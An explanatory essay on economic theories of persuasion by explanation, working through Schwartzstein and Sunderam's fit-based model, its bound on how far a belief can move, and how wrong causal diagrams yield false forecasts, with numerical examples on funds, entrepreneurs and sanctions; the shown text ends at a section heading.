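# Persuasion by explanations that fit the known data: how far it can go, what rivals change, and AI-written explanations for officials

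## Persuading with an explanation when the facts are already known

Model persuasion, also called narrative persuasion, is the attempt to change someone's decision by offering an explanation of facts they already have, without adding or falsifying any. The standard example comes from *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019). An entrepreneur has founded five companies; the first two failed and the last three succeeded. An investor considering the sixth knows this record and, left alone, would treat all five companies as evidence of one constant level of skill. An adviser who wants the deal to happen tells her that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Her estimate of the sixth company's chance of success rises from 57% to 80%. In the example, the investor's original reading is true, but the adviser's false reading fits the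 record better.

People often persuade others by explaining facts their audience already knows. An estate agent says that prices in a neighbourhood are high because of the schools, and the buyer, who knew the prices, starts thinking about schools. Prosecution and defence build opposite cases on the same evidence. During the technology bubble of the 1990s, analysts turned to page views when their companies looked poor on the usual financial measures. A July 1998 report cited Yahoo's forty million visitors to argue that the company was worth more than its market price. The buyer, the juror and the shareholder could all check the facts and find them correct, but the explanations changed how they connected those facts to what they wanted to know.

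### How this differs from persuasion by information

Economists had mostly studied persuasion by advisers who control what the listener learns, either by revealing or hiding evidence or by designing the test that produces it. The listeners in these theories are hard to fool. Little's (2023) overview of formal work on persuasion considers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs correctly. Under that assumption, a claim changes people's beliefs only if they think the speaker knows something they don't.

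The best-known case is the prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. His best investigation incriminates everyone who is guilty and three in seven of those who are innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40, who are all innocent. The judge convicts the 60 because an incriminating result means the defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she is still right to act as she does.

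This prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief. The judge's belief is 50% in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages to 30%, where she started. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this holds for any design. Evidence can spread out a rational listener's beliefs, but their average must equal her initial belief.

An adviser who supplies explanations is not bound by that limit. Suppose the entrepreneur's record had run the other way, three successes and then two failures. The adviser would say nothing about a change and let all five companies count. Whichever record turns up, he picks the reading that makes the entrepreneur look best, so the investor's estimate is sometimes higher than the evidence warrants and never lower. Averaged over all the records that might have occurred, she is too optimistic. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude more generally that this kind of persuasion, on average,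 hurts a listener who would have read the data correctly on her own. But a patient who can't interpret her test results may do better with a doctor's slanted reading than with none.

### State, prior, model and fit

A second example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam is simple enough to define the terms. Pat is considering investing in an actively managed fund. The fund is either good, meaning it will beat a cheap index fund, or bad. Nobody knows which, and this unknown fact on which the decision depends is the *state*.

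Pat's *prior* is the probability he gives each state before he looks at the data. He gives the good state 20%, which is close to the share of active funds that had beaten their passive benchmarks over the previous ten years (about 24%).

The only data are that the fund had high returns last year. To learn anything from this, Pat needs a *model*, a rule that gives the probability of the data in each possible state. In his model, 75% of good funds and 25% of bad funds have high returns in a given year. A model is the formal version of an explanation, and Pat's corresponds to "past returns are a fairly good sign of quality".

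*Bayes' rule* then turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability after the data:

posterior of a state = prior of that state × probability of the data in that state ÷ overall probability of the data

Out of a hundred funds, 20 are good, and 15 of those have a high year. The other 80 are bad, and 20 of those have a high year. So 15 of the 35 funds with a high year are good, which is 43%. Pat would invest only if the chance that the fund is good were at least 50%, so he keeps his money.

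The 35% calculated above is the *fit* of Pat's model, which is the probability of what he saw, averaged over the states with his prior as weights. Fit measures how unsurprising the data are under an explanation, not whether the explanation is true. Suppose a friend tells Pat that yearly returns are a coin toss, 50% for good and bad funds alike. That model has a fit of 50%, better than Pat's own, and under it his belief about the fund stays at 20%.

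A more elaborate explanation does not always fit the data better. Suppose an entrepreneur's only two companies have both failed, and an investor initially thought every success rate between zero and one equally likely. If the same rate applies to both companies, the probability of two failures is 1/3. If each company has its own independent rate, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The explanation with separate rates fits worse because a single low rate would make both failures likely.

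The *default explanation* is the model the listener would use if nobody offered another. For Pat it is the 75-and-25 rule. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also examine two extremes. At one, the listener has no idea what to make of the data and so ignores them. At the other, the listener's default is the truth, perhaps because a watchdog or an academic keeps repeating it. In their analysis, the listener can come up with the default after seeing the data, as people often do.

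### Explanations as causal diagrams

Many explanations are claims about what causes what, and economists represent these with a different tool, the *causal diagram*. It is a set of variables with arrows from cause to effect, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The papers call it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening to change the first may change the second. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys the work on such diagrams and builds most of it from three patterns.

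In a *chain*, a cause affects an outcome through something in between. *Narratives in economics* (2021), a review, gives the example trade policy → imports from China → employment. If the chain is right, knowing the trade policy does not improve your guess about employment once you know the level of imports.

In a *common cause*, one variable causes two others, as in fitness ← jogging → weight loss. Fitness and weight loss are correlated in the data although neither causes the other, and the correlation disappears among people who jog the same amount.

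A *common effect* is one result with two causes, and it behaves in the opposite way. Suppose a university admits students either for their ability or because their parents donate (ability → admission ← parental wealth). Ability and wealth may be unrelated in the whole population, but they are related among admitted students, because a student with rich parents may have needed less ability to get in.

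These differences let data rule out some false diagrams, but not all. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that a chain and a common cause produce the same pattern of correlations, so no amount of passive observation can separate them. In the jogging example, jogging is the common cause of fitness and weight loss. The same survey can fit the chain fitness → jogging → weight loss equally well, on which fit people jog more and the jogging takes off the weight. The two diagrams make different predictions about someone who gets fit by swimming. On the chain, that person would jog more and so lose weight, while on the common cause, getting fit would not affect their weight. An adviser who sells swimming lessons therefore has a reason to present the chain, whether or not it is true.

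With only two variables, there is even more freedom to choose an explanation. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) uses the example of the undisputed correlation between education and wages. Education may raise earnings, high-earning careers may lead people to get more schooling, or ability may drive both. A business school and an employer who would have to pay the fees will prefer different explanations, and an employee who checks only whether an explanation fits the correlation has no basis for choosing between them.

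A diagram by itself contains no numbers. The listener fits it to the correlations she observes, and if an arrow is wrong, her forecast can be wrong even when those correlations are accurate.

### What to write down for any case

Six things define a case of this kind. For the entrepreneur they are:

1. The data both sides see: five outcomes, in order.
2. The prior: before looking at the record, the investor thinks every success rate between zero and one equally likely.
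3. The default explanation: one success rate governs all five companies.
4. The explanations the listener will entertain: the rate may have changed at some point, in which case only the companies since then count.
5. The adviser's aim: the highest possible estimate, whereas the investor wants an accurate one.
6. The rule by which the listener chooses: she takes the adviser's explanation if its fit is at least as good as that of her default.

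The listener's prior limits how far the adviser can persuade. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show in an appendix that an adviser who could change the listener's prior as well as the listener's model could instill any belief he liked. But the adviser can't change the prior without referring to the data. Pat knows that good funds are rare, and the broker cannot simply assert that they are common.

The least settled part of the theory is which explanations the listener will consider. Schwartzstein and Sunderam take these as given. Their theory doesn't explain, for instance, why Pat will listen to stories about last year's returns but not to stories about where the fund manager went to university. Two analysts who make different assumptions about this can reach different conclusions about how far the same adviser could push the same person, so it is worth checking how much any result depends on those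 assumptions.

How listeners choose among explanations is also unsettled. Some economists assume that listeners choose the one that best fits the data, and others that they choose the most hopeful one. Burkovskaya and Starkov consider a stricter listener, who accepts a causal story only when the data rule out every rival.

### What the listener fails to do

None of this would work on a listener who did two things that people seldom do.

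Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the listener can judge other people's explanations but cannot come up with her own, like an audience that knows whether a joke is funny but could not have written it. This is quite believable for medical results or polling data. It is less believable for the entrepreneur, since most investors could work out for themselves that the entrepreneur may have learned from her first two failures. A listener who does think of this has a better default explanation, and the adviser has to beat that one instead.

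She would also allow for the adviser having chosen his story after seeing the record. With five companies there are four points at which things might have changed, so the adviser could try four alternative stories against the default and present only the one that suited him. A statistician who ran several tests and reported only the best one should correct for having run the others. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener makes no such correction, and they note that even social scientists have been slow to deal with this problem, since experimental economists only recently began registering hypotheses in advance.

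She also doesn't trust the adviser less for having an interest in the outcome. This assumption has experimental support, although it sounds like the weakest of all. In an investment game in Barron and Fries's *Narrative Persuasion* (2024), advisers proposed explanations of a company's results. These biased investors' beliefs even when the investors knew that the adviser probably had different interests and had no more information than they did. It is a laboratory game, and people may be warier with their savings. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider a more sceptical listener, and one who averages the explanations she hears instead of picking one, and report that their main results broadly hold.

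### Where the theory came from

The idea that persuasion can change how people interpret what they already know is older than the mathematical models of it. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote about it in 1974 and called it framing. *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2008) put it into an economic model in which people sort situations into categories and an advertiser can influence the sorting. For example, customers of the car-rental firm Avis already knew that it was smaller than Hertz. The slogan "We are number two. We try harder" added almost no information, but it moved second place from the category of losers to that of underdogs. Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016), which had circulated as a working paper since 2014, brought causal diagrams into economics. Its decision maker fits a mistaken diagram to accurate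 long-run data and acts on the result, with no adviser involved. Several papers between 2018 and 2021 added advisers. Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Jean Tirole wrote on narratives in moral reasoning. Kfir Eliaz, Spiegler and Heidi Thysen studied a sender who, as *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2024) summarises it, provides both the information and the means of interpreting it. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) treated political stories as causal diagrams and assumed that people are drawn to the hopeful ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, which is based on how well an explanation fits the known data, was published in the same journal in 2021.

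## Calculating how far an explanation can move a belief

In the theory of Schwartzstein and Sunderam, the listener compares how well the adviser's model and her default explanation fit the known data, using the same prior for both. If the adviser's model fits at least as well, she adopts it, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that looks best given her new belief. Otherwise she keeps her default explanation.

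A statistician would make the same choice by treating the two explanations as equally likely at the start, ignoring all others, and keeping whichever came out more probable. The listener isn't careless, but she gives a far-fetched explanation the same starting chance as a sensible one. This comparison doesn't show whether real people choose this way.

### The entrepreneur's record

On the investor's default explanation, one success rate, θ, governs all five companies. If she knew θ, the probability of this exact record, two failures and then three successes, would be (1 − θ)² × θ³. She doesn't know it, so the fit of her default is the average of that expression over all values of θ, which her prior treats as equally likely. For a record of s successes and f failures the average is

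s! × f! ÷ (s + f + 1)!

which here is 12/720, or 1/60 (about 1.7%). Her forecast for the next company is (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2), so 4/7, or 57%.

The adviser's claim that something changed after the second failure splits the record into two parts, each with its own unknown success rate. Two failures in a row have a probability of 1/3 and three successes in a row have a probability of 1/4, so the fit is their product, 1/12 (8.3%). Only the last three companies are used to forecast the next one, which has a 4/5, or 80%, chance of success.

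The adviser's model fits five times better because it can use a low rate for the bad years and a high one for the good years. No single rate fits both well, and even the best one, 60%, gives this record a probability of only 3.5%.

He could also have put the change somewhere else. The same formulas give the fit and the forecast for each version:

| Companies that count | Fit | Forecast for the next company |
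|---|---|---|
| All five (the default) | 1/60 | 57% |
| The last four | 1/40 | 67% |
| The last three | 1/12 | 80% |
| The last two | 1/36 | 75% |
| The last one | 1/60 | 67% |

All four alternatives pass the investor's test, although the last only ties, and all four raise her forecast. None of them would help someone who wanted her to turn the entrepreneur down, so that person would do best to say nothing.

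### The fund

Pat's case has only two states, so we can count funds instead of averaging over rates. Under his default, the count gave a fit of 35% (15 good funds and 20 bad ones out of a hundred) and a posterior of 43%, below the 50% he needs to invest.

Suppose the broker tells Pat that only good funds have high years. If Pat believed this, last year's high return would convince him that the fund is good. But only 20 funds in a hundred are good, so only 20 would have a high year if the broker were right. Pat's own explanation led him to expect 35. The broker's claim explains the high return less well than Pat's own explanation does, so he rejects it as too good to be true.

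The broker does better with a weaker claim, that good funds always have a high year but some bad ones do too. To fit the data as well as Pat's default, his explanation must imply that 35 funds have a high year, which means all 20 good funds and 15 of the 80 bad ones (18.75%). Pat's posterior that the fund is good is then 20/35, or 57%, and he invests. Pat's default also had 35 funds with a high year, but 15 of them were good and 20 were bad.

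Looking up how many funds had a high year wouldn't help Pat. If the answer were 35%, it would agree with both his own explanation and the broker's. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove more generally, in their *Online Appendix*, that a listener who knows exactly how common each kind of data is, but is otherwise open to any model, gets no extra protection against a single adviser. Pat would need to know how often *bad* funds have high years.

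Now suppose Pat is more pessimistic and thinks only 10% of funds are good. Under the same 75-and-25 rule, 7.5 good funds and 22.5 bad ones out of 100 have a high year, so the fit is 30%. The broker does best by claiming that all 10 good funds and 20 of the bad ones have a high year. That raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 10/30, or 33%. No other model gets him higher, so the broker can't make this sale by explaining last year's return.

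### Why a better fit means a smaller change

Both examples follow from a relationship between fit and *movement*. Movement measures how far a belief has shifted, and it equals the largest ratio of posterior to prior across the states. If Pat's belief in the good state rises from 20% to 50%, the ratio for that state is 2.5. Pat's belief in the bad state then falls from 80% to 50%, a ratio of 0.625, so movement is 2.5. A belief that doesn't change has a movement of 1.

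Schwartzstein and Sunderam's key result is that, for any belief an adviser might want to induce,

best possible fit = 1 ÷ movement

The proof needs only Bayes' rule. Dividing both sides of the rule by the prior and rearranging gives

probability of the data in a state = fit × (posterior of that state ÷ prior of that state)

The left side is a probability, so the right side can't exceed 1 in any state. The movement is the largest value of the ratio, so fit × movement is at most 1. The fit of any model that induces the belief is therefore at most 1 ÷ movement.

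Some model reaches this figure. For the belief the adviser wants, it sets the probability of the data in each state to that state's ratio divided by the movement. None of these probabilities is above 1, so the model is legitimate. Its fit is the sum of each probability times the state's prior. Since prior times ratio is the posterior, and the posteriors add up to 1, the fit is 1 ÷ movement. Bayes' rule applied to this model gives the belief the adviser wanted.

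A model that moves Pat to 50% can have a fit of at most 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. In the model that reaches this limit, every good fund and a quarter of bad funds have a high year. Its fit is better than the 35% of Pat's default model, so the broker can persuade him.

At one extreme, an explanation can say that a high year was bound to happen whatever the fund's quality. Its fit is 100%, but it teaches Pat nothing about the fund, because a high year would be equally likely for a good fund and a bad one. For the other extreme, Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody could use it to convince you that he is the next LeBron James, because players make free throws all the time. A free throw that proved someone to be a once-in-a-generation talent would have to be about as rare as the talent.

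### The limit and how to use it

The adviser's model must fit at least as well as the default, and the data can't have a probability above 1 in any state. Putting these two facts into Bayes' rule gives a limit on what he can make the listener believe:

posterior of any state ≤ prior of that state ÷ fit of the default

Conversely, if a belief stays within the limit in every state, some model induces that belief and fits at least as well as the default. A listener willing to consider that model will adopt it. So for a listener open to any explanation, the limit describes exactly what an adviser can achieve.

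To apply it to a particular case:

1. List the states and write down the listener's prior for each.
2. For each state, write down how probable the data are under the listener's default explanation. Multiply by the prior and add up the results. This is the fit of the default.
3. Divide the prior of the state the adviser favours by that fit. If the answer is 100% or more, the rule sets no limit.
4. Compare the answer with the probability at which the listener would act. If it falls short, no explanation of these data can get her there.
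5. If it doesn't fall short, work out the explanation the adviser would need, and ask whether the listener would take it seriously.

A shortcut for steps 3 and 4 is to divide the prior by the probability at which the listener would act. The adviser can succeed only if the default's fit is no higher than the result. For Pat the result is 20% ÷ 50%, or 40%, and his default has a fit of 35%, which is below that limit.

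The limit disappears in an example from Ji (2024), *Timing decision in model-based persuasion*, in which a mechanic advises the owner of a noisy tractor. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the tractor is broken, and that 40% of broken tractors and 20% of working ones make this noise. The fit of his default is 12% + 14%, or 26%, and his posterior is 12/26, or 46%. Step 3 gives 30 ÷ 26, which is over 100%. The mechanic can tell him that 90% of broken tractors make this noise and working ones never do. That explanation has a fit of 27%, so the owner accepts it and is now certain that he needs a repair. Under Ji's general condition, an adviser can make the listener certain whenever the listener's prior for the favoured state is higher than the fit of the default.

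The same condition makes it much easier to push Pat away from the fund than towards it, because his prior for the bad state is 80%, far above 35%. An adviser selling something else could tell him that only reckless, bad funds have such a year and that 44% of them do. The fit is 80% × 44%, just over 35%, so if Pat were willing to consider this explanation, he would conclude that a high return proves the fund is bad.

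Step 5 matters because the limit can be very loose. For the entrepreneur, the fit of the default is 1/60, so the adviser can multiply the investor's prior on any range of success rates by up to 60. He does best by putting all of her belief on the top sixtieth of the range, the rates above 98.3%, which raises her forecast to 99%. But she would then have to believe that entrepreneurs who almost never fail always start with exactly two failures and three successes, and that nobody else ever has such a record. It is hard to imagine an investor accepting that. With stories of the form "something changed", the adviser can raise her forecast to 80%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam say that a listener open to everything is unrealistic, and that they use her to show what the requirement of fit rules out by itself. So a limit below the point at which the listener would act is reassuring, but a limit above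 it shows only that she might be persuaded to act.

The result also depends on how finely someone describes the data. In one version of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, returns can be low, high or very high. Pat expects very high returns from 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones, and merely high returns from 60% and 20%. These add up to his original 75% and 25%. Suppose the fund's return was very high. If Pat records it as "high or better", the fit of his default is 35% and the limit is 57%. If he records it as "very high", the fit is only 7%, and the broker can convince him that very high returns come only from good funds. The extra detail makes no difference under Pat's own default, which gives a posterior of 43% either way. It's safest to do the calculation with the data in as much detail as the adviser's explanation uses.

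### What gives an adviser more room

*Surprising data.* The worse the default explanation fits the data, the higher the limit, so an adviser can move a belief furthest just after something the listener can't account for. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example is that it's easier to convince people that global warming has paused after an unusually cold month than after an unusually warm one, because a cold month fits poorly with the belief that the world is warming. Likewise, a voter who thought a candidate competent is easier to convince that a terrible gaffe meant nothing than a voter who expected gaffes.

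This also works against honest advisers. Many individual investors see patterns in share prices that aren't there. Their explanations fit the past very well, so an academic who tells them that returns are unpredictable has trouble persuading them.

*Noisy data.* Some subjects, such as share prices, constantly produce puzzling data. People are willing to hear that "this time is different" about financial markets but not about the sunrise, because they already have a ready explanation for the sunrise. In one common kind of chart reading, a share has a "support" price at which buyers step in and a "resistance" price at which sellers do. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply their framework to a share that starts at 3, rises to its resistance at 4, falls in two steps to its support at 2 and then rises again. If price moves were coin tosses, these four moves would have a probability of 6%. In the chart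 reader's model, the share has a 75% chance of falling at each move after it touches the resistance, until it reaches the support, where it has a 75% chance of rising. This makes the probability 21%. The chart reader has the advantage of drawing the lines after seeing the prices.

They did the same calculation for Amazon's share price from 8 to 28 January 2019, using levels that a firm selling investment advice had published. The price record was more than four times as probable under the chart model as under coin tossing, and the chart model implied that the price was likely to rise. Another analyst saw a different pattern in the same month's prices and recommended betting on a fall.

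Their simulations show how much this matters when the listener's default is the truth. They tossed a simulated coin 100 times and let an adviser, who wanted the chance of heads to look high, claim that only the most recent tosses counted. He could choose any number of tosses, provided his model fitted the data at least as well as the truth. They repeated this 5,000 times for each of 40 different coins. Knowing the truth protected the listener quite well when the coin rarely came up heads, but it hardly helped when the coin was close to fair, because it is easy to find a run of random tosses that looks like a change in the chance of heads.

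*Openness to many readings.* Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that nobody will believe getting older, all else equal, makes you less likely to die. But people will entertain almost any story about the effect of a particular food, so there is far more room to persuade them about diet than about aging.

Ji's *Consistency and Strategic Disclosure in Model-based Persuasion* considers a listener who insists that one rule must explain every data point. In Ji's example, the data are a head followed by a tail, and the listener's prior for the state the adviser favours is 20%. By default she thinks the coin is fair in both states, so the fit is 25%. Without the demand for consistency, the adviser could raise her belief in the favoured state to at most 20 ÷ 25, or 80%, by saying that "head, then tail" is certain in that state and has a probability of about 6% in the other.

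The listener who insists on one rule won't accept that. If each toss comes up heads with the same probability p, a head followed by a tail has probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%. The adviser can no longer claim that the good state made the data inevitable. The fair coin already reaches 25% in both states, so he can't improve on it, and her belief stays at 20%.

The demand for consistency restricts the adviser more as a mixed record gets longer. With ten tosses, five of each, Ji's formula divides the limit by 1,024. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024 under the fair-coin default, so the demand exactly cancels the extra room the longer record gave the adviser, and she again stays at 20%. But the demand doesn't restrict him at all if every data point is the same, because a rule can make ten heads in a row certain.

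### Why more data can help the adviser

In theories of persuasion by information, giving the listener more data either restrains an adviser or has no effect. In persuasion by explanation, the effect depends on whether the data are *unambiguous* (the listener accepts only the true reading of them) or *ambiguous* (she will consider other readings). The two kinds of data enter the calculation in different places.

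The listener updates her prior correctly on unambiguous data, whatever the adviser says, and the limit then applies to the updated prior. Suppose Pat learns something about the fund that he would read in only one way, and it lowers his prior from 20% to 10%. The broker can no longer persuade him, because with a prior of 10% no story about last year's return can raise Pat's belief above 33%.

Ambiguous data lower the fit of the default. Suppose that Pat has two years of returns instead of one, a high year followed by a low year, and that under his default each year is a separate draw from the 75-and-25 rule. The probability of this record is 75% × 25% for a good fund and 25% × 75% for a bad one. Both are 18.75%, so under his default Pat learns nothing and stays at 20%. The fit of the default is also 18.75%, which is below his prior. The broker can now say that good funds always have a high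 year followed by a low year and that bad funds never do. This explanation has a fit of 20%, higher than the default's, so Pat accepts it and becomes certain that the fund is good. One good year could raise his belief to at most 57%, but adding a bad year removes that limit. If Pat insisted, like Ji's listener, on the same rule for both years, the limit would be 27% and he would keep his money.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that these effects hold in general for long records. If the ambiguous data stay fixed while unambiguous data accumulate, explanations eventually become unable to produce any given belief other than certainty of the truth. If instead the unambiguous data stay fixed while ambiguous data accumulate, the probability of the exact record under the default shrinks towards zero, and the adviser can eventually induce any belief that gives no weight to states the unambiguous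 data have ruled out. This second result assumes a listener open to every reading of the ambiguous data.

The paper's example is a candidate for US president. A long career would give her and her opponents a lot to interpret. But if she is 29, that can only mean she is ineligible, because the constitution requires a president to be at least 35.

More data can help the adviser even when the listener is less open to different explanations. In the coin simulations, the adviser could claim only that recent tosses count and earlier ones don't, yet his average exaggeration grew as the record got longer. A longer record has more places where something might have changed, which gives him more stories to choose from. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that the exaggeration stops growing if he may discard only the first one, two or three tosses, since those tosses matter less and less as the record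 grows.

### The prior is the listener's protection

If an adviser could supply the prior as well as the model, there would be no limit to how far he could move the listener's belief, because he would not have to trade movement against fit. He would tell her that the right starting belief is the one he wants her to hold and that what she just saw was bound to happen. This explanation has a fit of 100%, and since it makes the data certain, seeing them does not move her from that starting belief.

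The listener also needs to know how the state affects the outcome he cares about. An entrepreneur with a poor record might argue that her ability doesn't matter because every startup will do well next year. If an investor has no view about how much success depends on the founder, the rule allows him to accept this argument.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam think most listeners do have prior beliefs about the things they decide on, and that the exceptions may be cases such as laboratory experiments, where people face a question they have never considered. That seems optimistic. Pat has a prior because someone has counted how many funds beat the index. Plenty of decisions have no such count, and the size of the prior makes a big difference. This is the limit for Pat after one high year, with the same 75-and-25 default throughout:

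| Prior that the fund is good | Posterior under his default | Most the broker can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 33% |
| 20% | 43% | 57% |
| 30% | 56% | 75% |
| 40% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

The broker can get Pat to 50% only if Pat's prior is at least one in six. If Pat knows only that between 10% and 40% of funds are good, the limit could be anywhere from 33% to 89%, and he can't tell from the calculation whether he is safe. Finding out how common good funds are would help him more than another year of this fund's returns.

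## Tracing how a wrong causal diagram gives a false forecast

Pat's broker has to invent his probabilities, and someone with enough data on funds could show that they are false. An adviser who argues from a causal diagram only has to claim that some things cause others. The listener takes the numbers from the record herself, and they are all correct.

The limit on Pat's belief doesn't apply to this listener, because her record is long enough to give her the exact frequencies and she doesn't check how well the diagram fits them. How far the adviser can shift her beliefs depends on which variables he can include in the diagram and how he arranges them.

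### The listener's calculation

Spiegler set out the procedure in 2016. The listener takes the variables in the diagram one at a time. For each, she looks up how often it takes each value, given the values of its direct causes (the variables with arrows pointing into it). If nothing points into a variable, she uses its overall frequency. Then she multiplies:

probability of a combination of values = product, over all variables in the diagram, of P(variable | its direct causes)

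P(A | B) means the frequency of A among the cases where B holds. Statisticians call this the Bayesian-network factorization formula. For a chain, action → middle → outcome, it becomes

P(action) × P(middle | action) × P(outcome | middle)

To forecast the outcome of a particular action, she drops the first factor and sums the rest over the values of the middle variable.

This looks very like the chain rule of probability, which is true of any data whatsoever:

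P(action) × P(middle | action) × P(outcome | action and middle)

The two differ only in the last factor. In the diagram, the action affects the outcome only through the middle variable, so the listener leaves the action out when she looks up the outcome. If the diagram is right, this omission does not change her forecast.

Ambuehl and colleagues apply the formula to sixteen invented observations of three yes-or-no variables. The variables have no names, but the earlier university admissions example fits them. Half the applicants have rich parents and half are able, and the two are unrelated. The university admits three in four of those who have rich parents, are able, or both, and one in four of the rest. The true diagram is wealth → admission ← ability.

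Now suppose someone believes the chain wealth → admission → ability, perhaps because the university says that it makes people able. She counts the cases:

- The university admitted 6 of the 8 applicants with rich parents and 4 of the 8 without.
- Of the 10 it admitted, 6 are able. Of the 6 it rejected, 2 are able.

For an applicant with rich parents, she calculates 6/8 × 6/10 + 2/8 × 2/6, which is 53%. For an applicant without rich parents, she gets 4/8 × 6/10 + 4/8 × 2/6, or 47%. She concludes that having rich parents makes people more likely to be able, although exactly half of each group in the data is able.

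Her counts are all correct. Her mistake is using "6 of 10 admitted students are able" for both groups, when the figure is 3 of 6 for admitted students with rich parents and 3 of 4 for the others. The combined figure is too high for the first group and too low for the second, but her diagram implied that she didn't need to check for a difference.

### Levers, threats and opportunities

Eliaz and Spiegler use this procedure to describe political argument. They define a narrative as a causal diagram together with the variables chosen for it. Most of their examples have one variable besides the policy and the outcome, and the same variable can have either of two roles in the diagram.

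In a *lever narrative*, the policy changes the third variable, which then changes the outcome. One example is the earlier chain from trade policy through imports from China to employment. In the data, protection is associated with fewer imports, and fewer imports with more manufacturing jobs, so a listener who multiplies the probabilities along this chain concludes that protection creates jobs. But technological change might be moving imports and employment in opposite directions, in which case cutting imports with a tariff wouldn't bring the jobs back.

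In a *threat or opportunity narrative*, the third variable is an outside circumstance that affects the outcome alongside the policy. The policy can take advantage of it or guard against it but doesn't change it.

Their other example is a debate over sanctions against a hostile country whose regime the public would like to see fall. Three stories are available:

| Story | Diagram | Policy it favours |
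|---|---|---|
| Sanctions ruin the economy, and the regime falls | sanctions → economy → regime stability | Hawkish |
| Sanctions stir up nationalism, which props up the regime | sanctions → nationalism → regime stability | Dovish |
| Nationalism is fading, so now is the time to push | sanctions → regime stability ← nationalism | Hawkish |

The first two stories are both levers, but they favour opposite policies because they use different variables. The last two favour opposite policies even though they use the same variable. So an adviser with only one extra variable may be able to argue for either side by moving an arrow in the diagram.

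### The foreign-policy example

Eliaz and Spiegler work through the two nationalism stories with numbers to show how large the errors can be. In their example, the regime has a 50% chance of falling whatever the foreign policy. Nationalism in the rival country is strong only when policy is hawkish and the regime survives. They attribute the link between nationalism and the regime's survival to outside factors that neither story mentions.

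Suppose past governments were hawkish half the time. A hundred past episodes would then look like this:

| | Regime fell | Regime survived |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish policy | 25, nationalism weak | 25, nationalism strong |
| Dovish policy | 25, nationalism weak | 25, nationalism weak |

Anyone who compares the two rows can see that policy makes no difference. The stories persuade a listener who looks up only the frequencies that the diagram requires.

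The lever story is policy → nationalism → regime change. Nationalism is always weak under a dovish policy, and the regime fell in 50 of the 75 episodes with weak nationalism, so the forecast chance of regime change is 67%. Nationalism is weak only half the time under a hawkish policy, and no regime fell when it was strong, so the forecast is half of 67%, or 33%. The listener concludes that a softer policy toward the rival doubles the chance of regime change. Her mistake is to apply the 50 in 75 rate to both policies. When nationalism was weak, the regime always fell under a hawkish policy but only half the time under a dovish one.

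The diagram for the opportunity story is policy → regime change ← nationalism. Nationalism was weak in 75 of the 100 episodes. The regime fell whenever nationalism was weak and policy was hawkish, and survived whenever nationalism was strong, so the story forecasts a 75% chance of regime change under a hawkish policy. This time the forecast uses the right frequency of regime change but the wrong frequency of weak nationalism. Nationalism was weak in only half of the hawkish episodes, but a listener who thinks of it as an outside circumstance has no reason to count those episodes separately.

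The opportunity story's forecast for a dovish policy is less secure. It depends on how often the regime falls when policy is dovish and nationalism is strong, and this combination never occurs. Eliaz and Spiegler fill the gap by assuming that their pattern holds only approximately, so that every combination occurs very occasionally. They then calculate as if the pattern were exact and get a forecast of 37.5%, which amounts to assuming that the regime practically never falls in the missing case (75% × 50% + 25% × 0). If the rare exceptions had nothing to do with the regime's fate, the regime would fall in half of them and the forecast would be 50%. The highest possible forecast is 62.5%. All of these are below 75%, the forecast for a hawkish policy, so the story favours a hawkish policy in any case, but the size of the advantage depends on events that almost never happen.

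The forecasts also depend on how often governments have used each policy, though the true figure is always 50%. If a is the share of hawkish episodes, the lever story gives 1 ÷ (2 − a) for a dovish policy and half of that for a hawkish one. The opportunity story gives (2 − a) ÷ 2 for a hawkish policy and, under Eliaz and Spiegler's assumption, half of that for a dovish one.

| Share of hawkish episodes | Lever story: dovish | Lever story: hawkish | Opportunity story: dovish | Opportunity story: hawkish |
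|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 26% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 91% | 45% | 27.5% | 55% |

In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, the public chooses the more hopeful of the two stories. Each story becomes less misleading as the policy it favours becomes more common, so both stories persist.

People can make the same mistake without an adviser. Spiegler's *Dieter's Dilemma*, as Ambuehl and colleagues describe it, concerns a harmless symptom of a disease. A dietary supplement hides the symptom but doesn't affect the disease, so the true diagram is supplement → symptom ← disease. The dieter believes supplement → symptom → disease. Suppose she has the disease half the time, takes the supplement half the time, and the supplement always hides the symptom. She then thinks she has a 33% chance of disease with the supplement and 67% without it, the same numbers as in the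 lever story. The more regularly she takes it, the weaker the correlation she sees between symptom and disease, and the less effective the supplement looks. If the supplement is cheap enough to be worth taking at all, she ends up taking it some of the time.

*Causal Narratives* describes an experiment on whether people believe stories like these when they can see the data. The experiment used lever stories built from small datasets of this kind.

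### Diagrams that can't mislead

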